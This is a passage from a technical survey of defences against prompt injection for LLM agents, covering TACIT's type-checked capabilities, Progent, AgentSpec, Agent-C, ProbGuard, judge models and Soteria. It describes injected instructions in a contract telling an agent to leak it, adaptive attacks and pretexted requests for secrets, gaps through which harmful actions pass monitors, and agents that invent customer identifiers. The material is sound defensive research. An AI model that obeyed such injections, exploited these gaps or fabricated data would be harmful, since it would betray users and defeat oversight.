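If code can write to a file only through a reference to it, then a list of the references the code can reach also limits its effects. Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, has an experimental feature called capture checking that records such lists in types. The type T^{x₁, …, xₙ} describes a value of type T that can use at most the capabilities x₁ to xₙ, which form its *capture set*. For example, a function that takes a string and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. If its capture set were empty, the function would be *pure* and have the type `String -> Unit`.

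The compiler accepts a value with a smaller capture set wherever a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse. This rule also solves the problem with `map`. In Scala, the double arrow in `A => B` denotes a function that may hold any capabilities. The function passed to `map` can therefore hold its own capabilities, so *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* can give `map` the same type as in ordinary Scala.

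Without tracking, capabilities can escape. *What's in the Box* (2025) describes how a function can store a reference to a resource and use it after the intended period. Capture sets make such a stored reference visible in the function's type. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that capture sets can list only individual capabilities, and adds categories so that a type can exclude a whole class.

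### How TACIT checks an agent's program

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) on capture checking. An agent connects through the Model Context Protocol and submits programs as tool-call arguments. If the compiler accepts a program, a local interpreter runs it. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through a library supplied with the system. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines long.

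To use files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a directory and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that directory, passes it to the block, and withdraws it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later. The function's capture set would include the capability, but the type of the block's result can't refer to a capability that exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. In a real run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles, and the compiler rejected its program for the same reason. Commands and network connections work the same way.

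When the agent's code reads a file in a directory that the operator has marked as classified, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The code can transform the contents by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions. Such a function can count the words in a contract or convert it to capitals, but it can't print, save or send the contract, because each of those would require a capability. The result is also wrapped. If the agent prints it, the user's terminal shows the real contents, and the agent receives only the text `Classified(****)`.

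The agent's own model therefore never reads the contract, so it can't summarise it by itself. TACIT solves this with a separate model that the operator trusts, typically running on a local machine. The agent's program passes wrapped text to this model through a function called `chat` and gets a wrapped answer back. The trusted model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can distort its answer but can't make it act.

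One drawback is that the agent must write the function for `map` without knowing what is in the document. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, lets the trusted model write more code after it has read the contents. The compiler checks the new code under the same ban on capabilities.

Full Scala has features that would defeat these type checks. An unchecked cast could give a function that writes to a file the type of a pure function, and reflection lets a program find and call code by name at run time, so the compiler can't check those calls. TACIT compiles agents' code in *safe mode*, a restricted form of the language without these features. Safe mode can't ban exceptions, because even division by zero causes one, and an exception's message could contain a secret. TACIT therefore catches exceptions while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values,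 which it can wrap.

The guarantee depends on safe mode working as intended. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the underlying type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues leave the corresponding proof for safe mode to future work. The implementation at first used a validator that searched the code for forbidden patterns in place of the official safe mode, according to the project's documentation in March 2026 (lampepfl's *TACIT*). Such a validator can miss dangerous constructions that nobody thought to list.

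### The contract in TACIT

For the office task, suppose that the harness supplies two capabilities that are not in TACIT's own library. One, `maria`, can email wrapped text to Maria and nobody else. The other, `directory`, can search the outside firm's contact directory. The compiler would accept this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val older = readClassified("/contracts/old.txt")
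  val newer = readClassified("/contracts/new.txt")
  val request = older.flatMap(a =>
    newer.map(b => s"Summarise the changes:\n$a\n$b"))
  maria.send(chat(request))
}
```

The program reads both versions, combines them into a request, has the trusted model summarise the changes, and emails the summary. The functions passed to `map` and `flatMap` (a variant of `map` for functions whose result is already wrapped) only join pieces of text, so they are pure. The program doesn't look up Maria's address because the capability `maria` already specifies the recipient, but whoever creates that capability still has to choose the right Maria.

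Now suppose that the agent adds a line that types the contract into the directory's search box:

```scala
newer.map(text => directory.lookUp(text))
```

This function uses `directory`, so its type is `String ->{directory} Address`, but `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. The compiler therefore rejects the whole program before either file is opened. TACIT's compiler catches this leak, which Schneider's automaton missed. It doesn't need a list of ways to send information, as long as every tool that can send information requires a capability.

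Only the trusted model would read the invisible instruction to send a full copy to an outside address, and it can't send email. The agent's model can send email but never reads the instruction. This separation is stricter than the office task requires, since the company trusts the agent's model with the contract. The hidden text could still make the trusted model misstate the new price, and Maria would then receive the wrong price.

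### Leaks with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of secrets that held API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user was the attacker. Five of these requests asked for the secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator who needs to replace credentials in an emergency. Two models each ran all 131 trials once with the wrapper and once without it. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

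| Model | Trials | Secrets wrapped | Secrets not wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The totals understate the difference the wrapper makes, because most of the injections failed even without it. Sonnet resisted all 120 without help from types, so those trials are little evidence of TACIT's effect. The 11 malicious requests are better evidence. Without the wrapper, MiniMax gave up secrets in response to 8 of them and Sonnet in response to 2, both of which used a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model gave up any. Eleven requests is a small sample, so the better reason to expect the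 same result from other models is that the compiler applies the same rules to all of them.

The measure counts only secrets that appear in the agent's output. It would not count an injection that made the agent delete a file, give a wrong answer, or send a secret elsewhere without displaying it. Odersky and colleagues chose this measure because it matches the types' guarantee that classified data won't cross a declared boundary. That guarantee covers only files that somebody has marked as classified.

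The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. On the 120 trials with legitimate tasks, Sonnet answered correctly in 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax did so in 90.0% and 88.3%, respectively. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact of their setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

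They also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Ray tested a gate, which counts any success by the attacker, not only leaks. Across four domains and two models, 1 of 1,926 attacks succeeded, and that one is debatable. A user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an injected recommendation for another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the other hotel's name in the answer as a success for the attacker.

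Purity probably contributes little to this result. In the AgentDojo version, the published types of the tools for sending money and email list no capabilities, and according to the agent's instructions, side effects inside a function passed to `map` happen immediately. The protection seems to come mainly from the wrapper, which keeps emails, web pages and reviews out of the agent's prompt, so the agent never reads the instructions injected into them.

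TACIT's agents completed between 40% and 69% of the legitimate AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model and domain. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs. That is generous to TACIT for one of the two models, o4-mini-high, because CaMeL did better with it in all four domains. The widest gap was on office tasks, where CaMeL completed 81.4% and TACIT 52.9%.

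Zhao and colleagues ran the same attacks on LACUNA, and 8 of 1,898 succeeded. They note that their types don't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs.

### The cost of writing typed programs

Having to write Scala might make an agent worse at its ordinary work. Odersky and colleagues compared typed programs with conventional tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

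| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |

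Typed programs did slightly better on all the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench and slightly worse on the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. Odersky and colleagues credit the gains to structured results and helpful error messages from the compiler. The published types of the customer-service tools, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation`, include no capabilities, so τ²-bench mostly tested whether the models could write typed Scala. SWE-bench Lite is a better test of working within permissions because it required the agent to use TACIT's file and command capabilities.

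On τ²-bench, the agents had to rewrite between 0.32% and 7.93% of their programs because of errors, depending on the model and domain. Those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compiling takes less than a second, so most of the delay comes from querying the model again.

LACUNA's results are less encouraging. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail programs. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rejection rate rose from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecom, where most turns made no progress. A weak model is safe here partly because few of its programs run. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. Stronger models would probably write better Scala.

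### Harm that passes the type checker

Types over-approximate what a program can do, so the compiler rejects some harmless programs. In one of TACIT's runs, an agent wrote a helper function to print the first few lines of some source files, and the compiler rejected it because the declared type of its argument left out the file capability. In another, an agent tried to write classified text to a file inside the secrets directory. The compiler rejected this too, though it may well have been harmless, because a pure function can't write to any file. The agent could have used `writeClassified`, which saves wrapped text to a classified file.

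The more serious errors occur when the type checker accepts a harmful program. A capture set records which capabilities code may use but not what it does with them. TACIT's file handles allow reading, writing, appending and deleting, so the compiler would accept a program that summarises the contract and then deletes the old version. A designer could prevent this by providing a separate read-only handle type. Otherwise, any action the permission allows will pass the type checker, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

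The agent also writes the permission requests. The type of `requestFileSystem` accepts any string as the directory, including a path that covers the whole disk. The block structure makes an excessive request easy to find, but the library or a reviewer still has to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that a type system enforces the permissions a developer grants but doesn't determine which ones the task needs.

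The system relies on some code whose safety the compiler doesn't verify. A library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode and leaves the author responsible for its safety. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that changes memory to store earlier results, but in a way no caller can observe. A mistake in such a module could make every program that uses it unsafe. `chat` must also be trusted, because its type lists no capabilities even though it contacts a language model. It is safe only if the model's provider doesn't keep the text or use it in later answers.

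TACIT's guarantee ends when a program starts an external command. An example in its library documentation grants permission to run `python` and then executes a script. The types limit which commands the agent may start, but they don't cover what the script does, and a Python script can open its own network connections. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox, which restricts a process from outside. An agent's built-in shell, file and web tools also bypass the compiler, so the project's documentation advises users to disable them. The types also don't detect errors in the summary itself or leaks through timing.

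Finally, the compiler leaves several of TACIT's rules to the library, which checks them only when the program runs. Most concern the contents of strings, such as file paths, which a program may not compute until then.

| Rule | When TACIT checks it |
|---|---|
| A function passed to `map` uses no capabilities | before the program runs |
| A file capability doesn't outlive its block | before the program runs |
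| The agent's code uses no reflection or unchecked casts | before the program runs |
| A file path lies inside the requested directory | when the program uses the path |
| A network host is on the requested list | when the program contacts the host |
| A command is on the requested list | when the program starts the command |

The timing of a check affects how much damage a bad program can do. Zhao and colleagues show this with a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller expects a number. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. The library's run-time checks don't prevent the subtraction, because it happens before the program returns the text.

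## Inspecting each action as it is attempted

An agent that issues ordinary tool calls has no compiler to reject its mistakes, so something between the agent and its tools has to check each call. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that validates every access to a resource against a policy. It has three requirements: the system must always invoke it, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats several recent defences for agents as reference monitors at the tool boundary and uses Anderson's requirements as a checklist. A defence fails the first requirement if the agent can reach a tool by another route. Letting a language model write the policy makes the third harder to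 meet.

### One email call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose rules cover tool names and arguments. For the contract task, a policy in simplified notation might be:

```
allow read_file        when path in ["old.txt", "new.txt"]
allow summarise
allow look_up_contact  when name == "Maria"
allow send_email       when to == "maria@example.com"
```

Suppose the agent has read the invisible instruction in the new version and tries to email the full contract to the outside "archive" address.

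1. **Interception.** Progent sits between the agent and its tools, so the call reaches Progent before the mail server.
2. **Rule lookup.** Progent selects the rules for `send_email`. If some rules forbid calls and others allow them, it applies the forbidding ones first.
3. **Argument check.** It substitutes the call's actual arguments into each rule's condition. The address isn't Maria's, so the condition is false.
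4. **Decision.** No rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. By default, it returns an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can continue. A developer can have it end the run or ask the user instead.
5. **Log.** The refusal goes into the agent's prompt like any other tool result. Progent's rules need no further record because they concern only the current call. A monitor with rules about the order of calls also has to store each call and its result.

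When the agent later emails the summary to Maria, the condition is true, so the email goes out. The policy also stops the agent from typing the contract price into the directory's search box, because the agent may only look up the name "Maria". The policy doesn't check the body of the email, so a wrong summary would still be sent.

### Changing the rules during a run

The policy's last rule contains an address that the agent doesn't have until the fourth step of its plan. Progent therefore has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request, before the model sees any outside content, and then propose changes as tool results arrive. Those results may contain injected text, so a separate check limits which changes are allowed.

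Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a *narrowing* if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise an *expansion*. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, classifies each change. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval from a person or from a setting the user chose in advance. An injected instruction may cause the model that writes the policy to propose an expansion, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

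The order of steps still matters. Suppose the first policy allows email to any address, and the lookup later narrows this to Maria's. If the agent reads the poisoned contract before it looks her up, the policy allows an email to the attacker in between. Leaving email out of the first policy closes this gap, but then somebody has to approve expanding the policy to include Maria's address. Looking her up before opening the contract would avoid both problems.

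Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They set it to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did its legitimate tasks about as well as before. With the first policy and no later changes, attack success was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, which limited the amount of review needed. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

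### An attacker who adapts

Benchmarks like these use a fixed set of attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve earlier defences that tried to make models recognise or resist injected text. For most of them, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. When other researchers designed attacks specifically against them, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

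Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack aimed at the model that proposes policy changes. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer, and ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, three times. Average attack success was 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. With Progent in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

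Adapting an attack to Progent could still help an attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may reflect a weak attack. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, or one optimised with access to the model's weights. One of the three applications also can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. The small model answered the user's questions and ignored the injections. Excluding that application, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

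With the protection in place, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o, so a weak policy writer is a likely cause. Narisetty and colleagues' account of these drawbacks is more persuasive because they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

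### Triggers and predicates

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule applies before any bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A change in the environment or the end of a task can also trigger a rule, and other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

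Progent blocks any call that its rules don't allow, while AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule catches it. AgentSpec is therefore less likely to block harmless calls that nobody anticipated, but it relies more on whoever writes the rules to foresee the harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories and wrote rules by hand for those categories. Their detailed counts show that the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and that the rules flagged 333 of the programs. They report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions, which fits these counts if one leaves out two categories where the agent ran code but never took the risky action. They then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false. Evaluating the rules took around 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average.

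Writing rules by hand is slow, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs in cases it hadn't seen. For a simulated household robot, 95.56% of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed almost three in ten hazards. They did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove, for example. One rule banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

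### Rules about order

Many policies depend on what the agent did earlier. A shop may require its agent to identify a customer before opening an order, for example. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. Its most useful form is Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂), where P and Q are tools and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions. A trace satisfies it if:

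for every time t at which the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, there is an earlier time t′ < t at which the agent called Q and φ₂ holds.

In the shop, P opens an order and Q finds a customer by email address. φ₁ is always true, so the rule covers every order. φ₂ requires that the search succeeded and that the order belongs to the customer it found. The trace may not show who owns the order, so the tool's developer supplies a read-only function that looks up the owner in the shop's database. A similar function lets Agent-C enforce a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card.

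Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the call and steer the model away from the same choice. Commercial providers don't give enough access for that, so Agent-C has to query a closed model again from the beginning.

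Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C on τ-bench with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether a call follows a policy written in English. The table shows their results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as percentages of tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Monitor | Retail: no rule broken | Retail: completed | Airline: no rule broken | Airline: completed |
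|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

Agent-C's perfect scores follow from its design, since it never runs a call that the solver rejects, but they still depend on whether the formal rules mean the same as the English policy. The completion rates are more informative. Agent-C finished about twice as often as the unmonitored agent, even though it had to follow the rules, because many of the unmonitored agent's failures were rule violations.

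Stronger models benefit less from monitoring on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, broke no rule in 93.0% of retail tasks without a monitor, and Agent-C raised its completion rate only from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C made a larger difference on 17 retail tasks in which the user tried to obtain something forbidden. Sonnet did the harmful thing in 29.4% of those runs without a monitor, even though its instructions contained the policy, and in none of them with Agent-C. Monitoring also slowed the work. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor.

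### Language models as judges

A judge model spares developers the work of writing formal rules, and it can apply rules that are hard to formalise. But it can also fail badly, as DynaGuard's results show. In one run, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first verifying the customer's identity. The call itself was valid, but the agent had skipped the identity check, and DynaGuard didn't flag the violation. On the retail tasks with a malicious user, Qwen3-32B took the harmful action in 19.6% of runs with DynaGuard and 13.7% without it. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but the results give no evidence that DynaGuard prevented harm.

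A judge also reads text that an attacker may be able to influence, so Anthropic keeps tool results and the agent's prose away from the model that approves actions in Claude Code. Even a judge that rarely errs may eventually fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to prompt injection in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Those figures are for an agent, but a judge that makes occasional mistakes has the same weakness. Progent, by contrast, blocks a call that breaks one of its rules however many times the attacker repeats it, unless the policy changes.

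Ready-made toolkits such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaFirewall include model-based checks. According to Dantas and colleagues, LlamaFirewall runs in production at Meta and cut the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. They attribute the remaining successes to attackers who found another route. They judge that it addresses hostile inputs but only partly addresses the safety of tool calls.

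### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far act only on a call that breaks a rule, which may be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule allows both turning on the stove and walking to the porch, so when the ten minutes run out, the monitor has no bad action to block.

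ProbGuard estimates the risk in advance. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a new run, ProbGuard uses the chain to compute the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

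Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard with GPT-4o-mini controlling a simulated robot, using 30 recorded runs for each task. It either stopped the robot or prompted the model to reconsider.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
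| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

The strictest setting prevents almost all unsafe behaviour, but largely by stopping the robot from doing anything. Asking the model to reconsider is a better compromise for most purposes, though one run in seven is still unsafe.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on driving software that contains no language model. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a violation, came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised false alarms in every safe case. At 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would not be much use to a driver.

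The predictions depend on the quality of the recordings and on the expert's choice of facts. The researchers acknowledge that thirty runs are far fewer than the formal accuracy guarantees require. There is also no reason to expect a chain learned from ordinary runs to predict new behavior caused by a prompt injection.

### The verifier tax

A monitor can block a bad action and still leave the user's task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both blocking and task completion on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the monitored version, the same model also acted as a verifier, with the airline's or shop's rules in its prompt. It could reject a call and explain why, and the agent could then revise the call. After three rejections in one turn, the system ran the last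 proposal anyway. No reference monitor should do this, though it happened in under 1.5% of the monitored runs.

With GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals it should have blocked. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The table compares the baseline with the monitored version, in percentages of tasks.

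| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Despite the phrase "verifier tax", checking did not make the agents worse at completing tasks safely. They almost never did so without a verifier, and with one they did slightly better if anything. Across all the monitored runs, those with a verifier rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or other error. The verifier did clearly add computation. Together with a planning step that the baseline lacked, it multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

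Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one baseline run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up a made-up name and postcode. The benchmark's database accepted them, and the agent completed the task. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail runs contained a violation of this kind. This seems inconsistent with an interception rate of 94.1%, unless that rate leaves out most of the invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to establish where an identifier came from. For this purpose, they propose replacing it with a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session.

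Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding from a single study in their review, but rate the evidence for it "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Nobody has replicated the study, and it covers only one benchmark. Their summary of the claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe completion), goes further than the study's own results. They also suggest that blocked agents might struggle because refusals are rare in training data, so a refusal puts the model in an unfamiliar situation where one mistake leads to another. No study in their review tests this explanation.

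On the same benchmark, Agent-C roughly doubled safe completion with Qwen3-32B, which suggests the tax is avoidable. The two studies used different models and counted violations differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. But Agent-C's checks were exact, and it kept looking for a call that the rules allowed, whereas Sah and colleagues' agents had to work out an alternative from criticism written by a model no better than their own.

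### Harm that passes a check on each call

Some harm consists entirely of permitted actions. If the policy allows email to Maria, the agent can email her forty times, and Progent will approve each message. A monitor that keeps a trace could limit the number, but only if someone has written that rule. Shi and colleagues also exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. When a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, planted text may lead it to pick the attacker's product, and the purchase is a legitimate call. The same goes for harm that lies only in the agent's text output, such as a misstated price in a summary.

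Monitors are also weak at making agents do things, as the theory of safety and liveness predicts. Suppose the company requires the agent to make an entry in a register after reading a confidential contract. Agent-C can express this rule but can enforce it only when the agent tries to finish. If the entry is missing at that point, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the agent has already read the contract without making the entry. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without such an error.

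A monitor can also make a series of correct decisions that leave the user worse off. For example, it may let an agent cancel a passenger's flight and then block the replacement booking because the airline forbids the agent's payment method, which leaves the passenger without a flight. This is one reason to pair a monitor with a verified plan.

Finally, a monitor can judge only the calls it intercepts, not what happens inside them. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but then the agent's built-in tools bypass it. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code. Even then, a call that runs a Python program counts as a single action, however much the program does. One AgentSpec rule searches the program's source code for a web address outside an approved list and for a command that outputs the content. Wang and colleagues concede that analysing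 how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Similarly, Agent-C's checks on stored data are reliable only if nothing else changes the data between the check and the action. If another program updates an order's payment record just after the check, Agent-C may allow a refund to the wrong account.

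## Proving a plan against rules and enforcing it during execution

A system has to check the cancellation and the replacement booking together, before the agent makes either call, to avoid leaving a passenger without a flight. Downloaded software poses a similar problem. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that a program's author supply a proof of safety with the program. The recipient's computer derives from the code the logical statement that must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes it. Finding such a proof can be hard, but checking one is quick and requires no trust in the author.

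Few programmers can prove much about a large program. *Model-Carrying Code* (2003), by R. Sekar and colleagues, therefore replaced the proof with a model, a simplified description of the program's security-relevant behaviour. The recipient checks the model against a policy before running the program, then monitors the program to make sure it stays within the model. If the model is wrong, the monitor stops the program the first time it departs from the model.

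Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, tries to prove that an agent's plan obeys a set of rules before the agent calls any tool, and it checks each call against the same rules while the agent works.

### Contracts and rules

A tool contract covers a single call to a tool. It states what the tool requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it guarantees about its results (the postcondition). For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

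Rules about several calls take the form of logical formulas over the trace. The airline's rule about flown flights is:

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

Here `NoFlown` is a tool that returns true if the passenger has flown none of the flights, rid is the reservation number, r is a call's result, and ≺ means "happened before". For every cancellation, the trace must contain an earlier `NoFlown` call on the same reservation that returned true. A formula of the same shape could cover the email to Maria:

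∀ c : Send. ∃ c′ : LookUp. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.name = "Maria" ∧ c′.r = c.to

Formulas can also require that one value depend on another, for example that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions. A person then goes through the policy clause by clause, corrects the draft and adds missing rules. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. Each set of rules applies to every task in its domain.

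### A graph of guarded steps

The agent writes its plan in a small language that describes a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each edge carries at most one action and a condition called a guard. In simplified notation, the faulty cancellation plan from the first section is:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = GetReservation(rid)         → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = HoursSince(resv.created)     → CHECK_RULES
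CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                       → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel(rid, reason)                → DONE
```

`DONE` marks a completed task, and `NOT_PERMITTED` marks a safe refusal. This version omits the other grounds for cancellation that the real policy allows, such as insurance.

The plan also has a contract, which guarantees that the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. A rebooking plan could similarly guarantee that the passenger ends up with either the new booking or the old one, so it would have to check the payment method before cancelling anything.

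Contracts also let one plan use another as if it were a tool. Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, so the agent can handle "cancel my reservation and refund me" by combining two of them. The verifier checks the larger plan using only the contracts of its parts.

Some steps need judgement, such as choosing suitable flights. The plan can leave these to a language model and state a condition that the answer must meet, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and Soteria tests it when the answer arrives. The plan language doesn't allow loops, but it has an operation that repeats an action for each item in a list.

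### Three proof obligations

To reason about every possible booking at once, the verifier computes a *symbolic state* Σ(s) for each node s. This is a formula that describes everything known about the plan's variables when execution reaches that node. Crossing an edge adds the edge's guard g and the postcondition Q of the tool it calls:

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

If several edges lead to the same node, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". In the cancellation plan, the known facts accumulate as follows:

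1. At `LOOKUP`, the reservation number is valid, because the plan's own precondition requires it.
2. At `CHECK_AGE`, `resv` also satisfies whatever the lookup tool guarantees.
3. At `CHECK_RULES`, `hrs` is also the age of the booking in hours.
4. At `DO_CANCEL`, hrs ≤ 24 holds as well, while at `NOT_PERMITTED`, hrs > 24 does.

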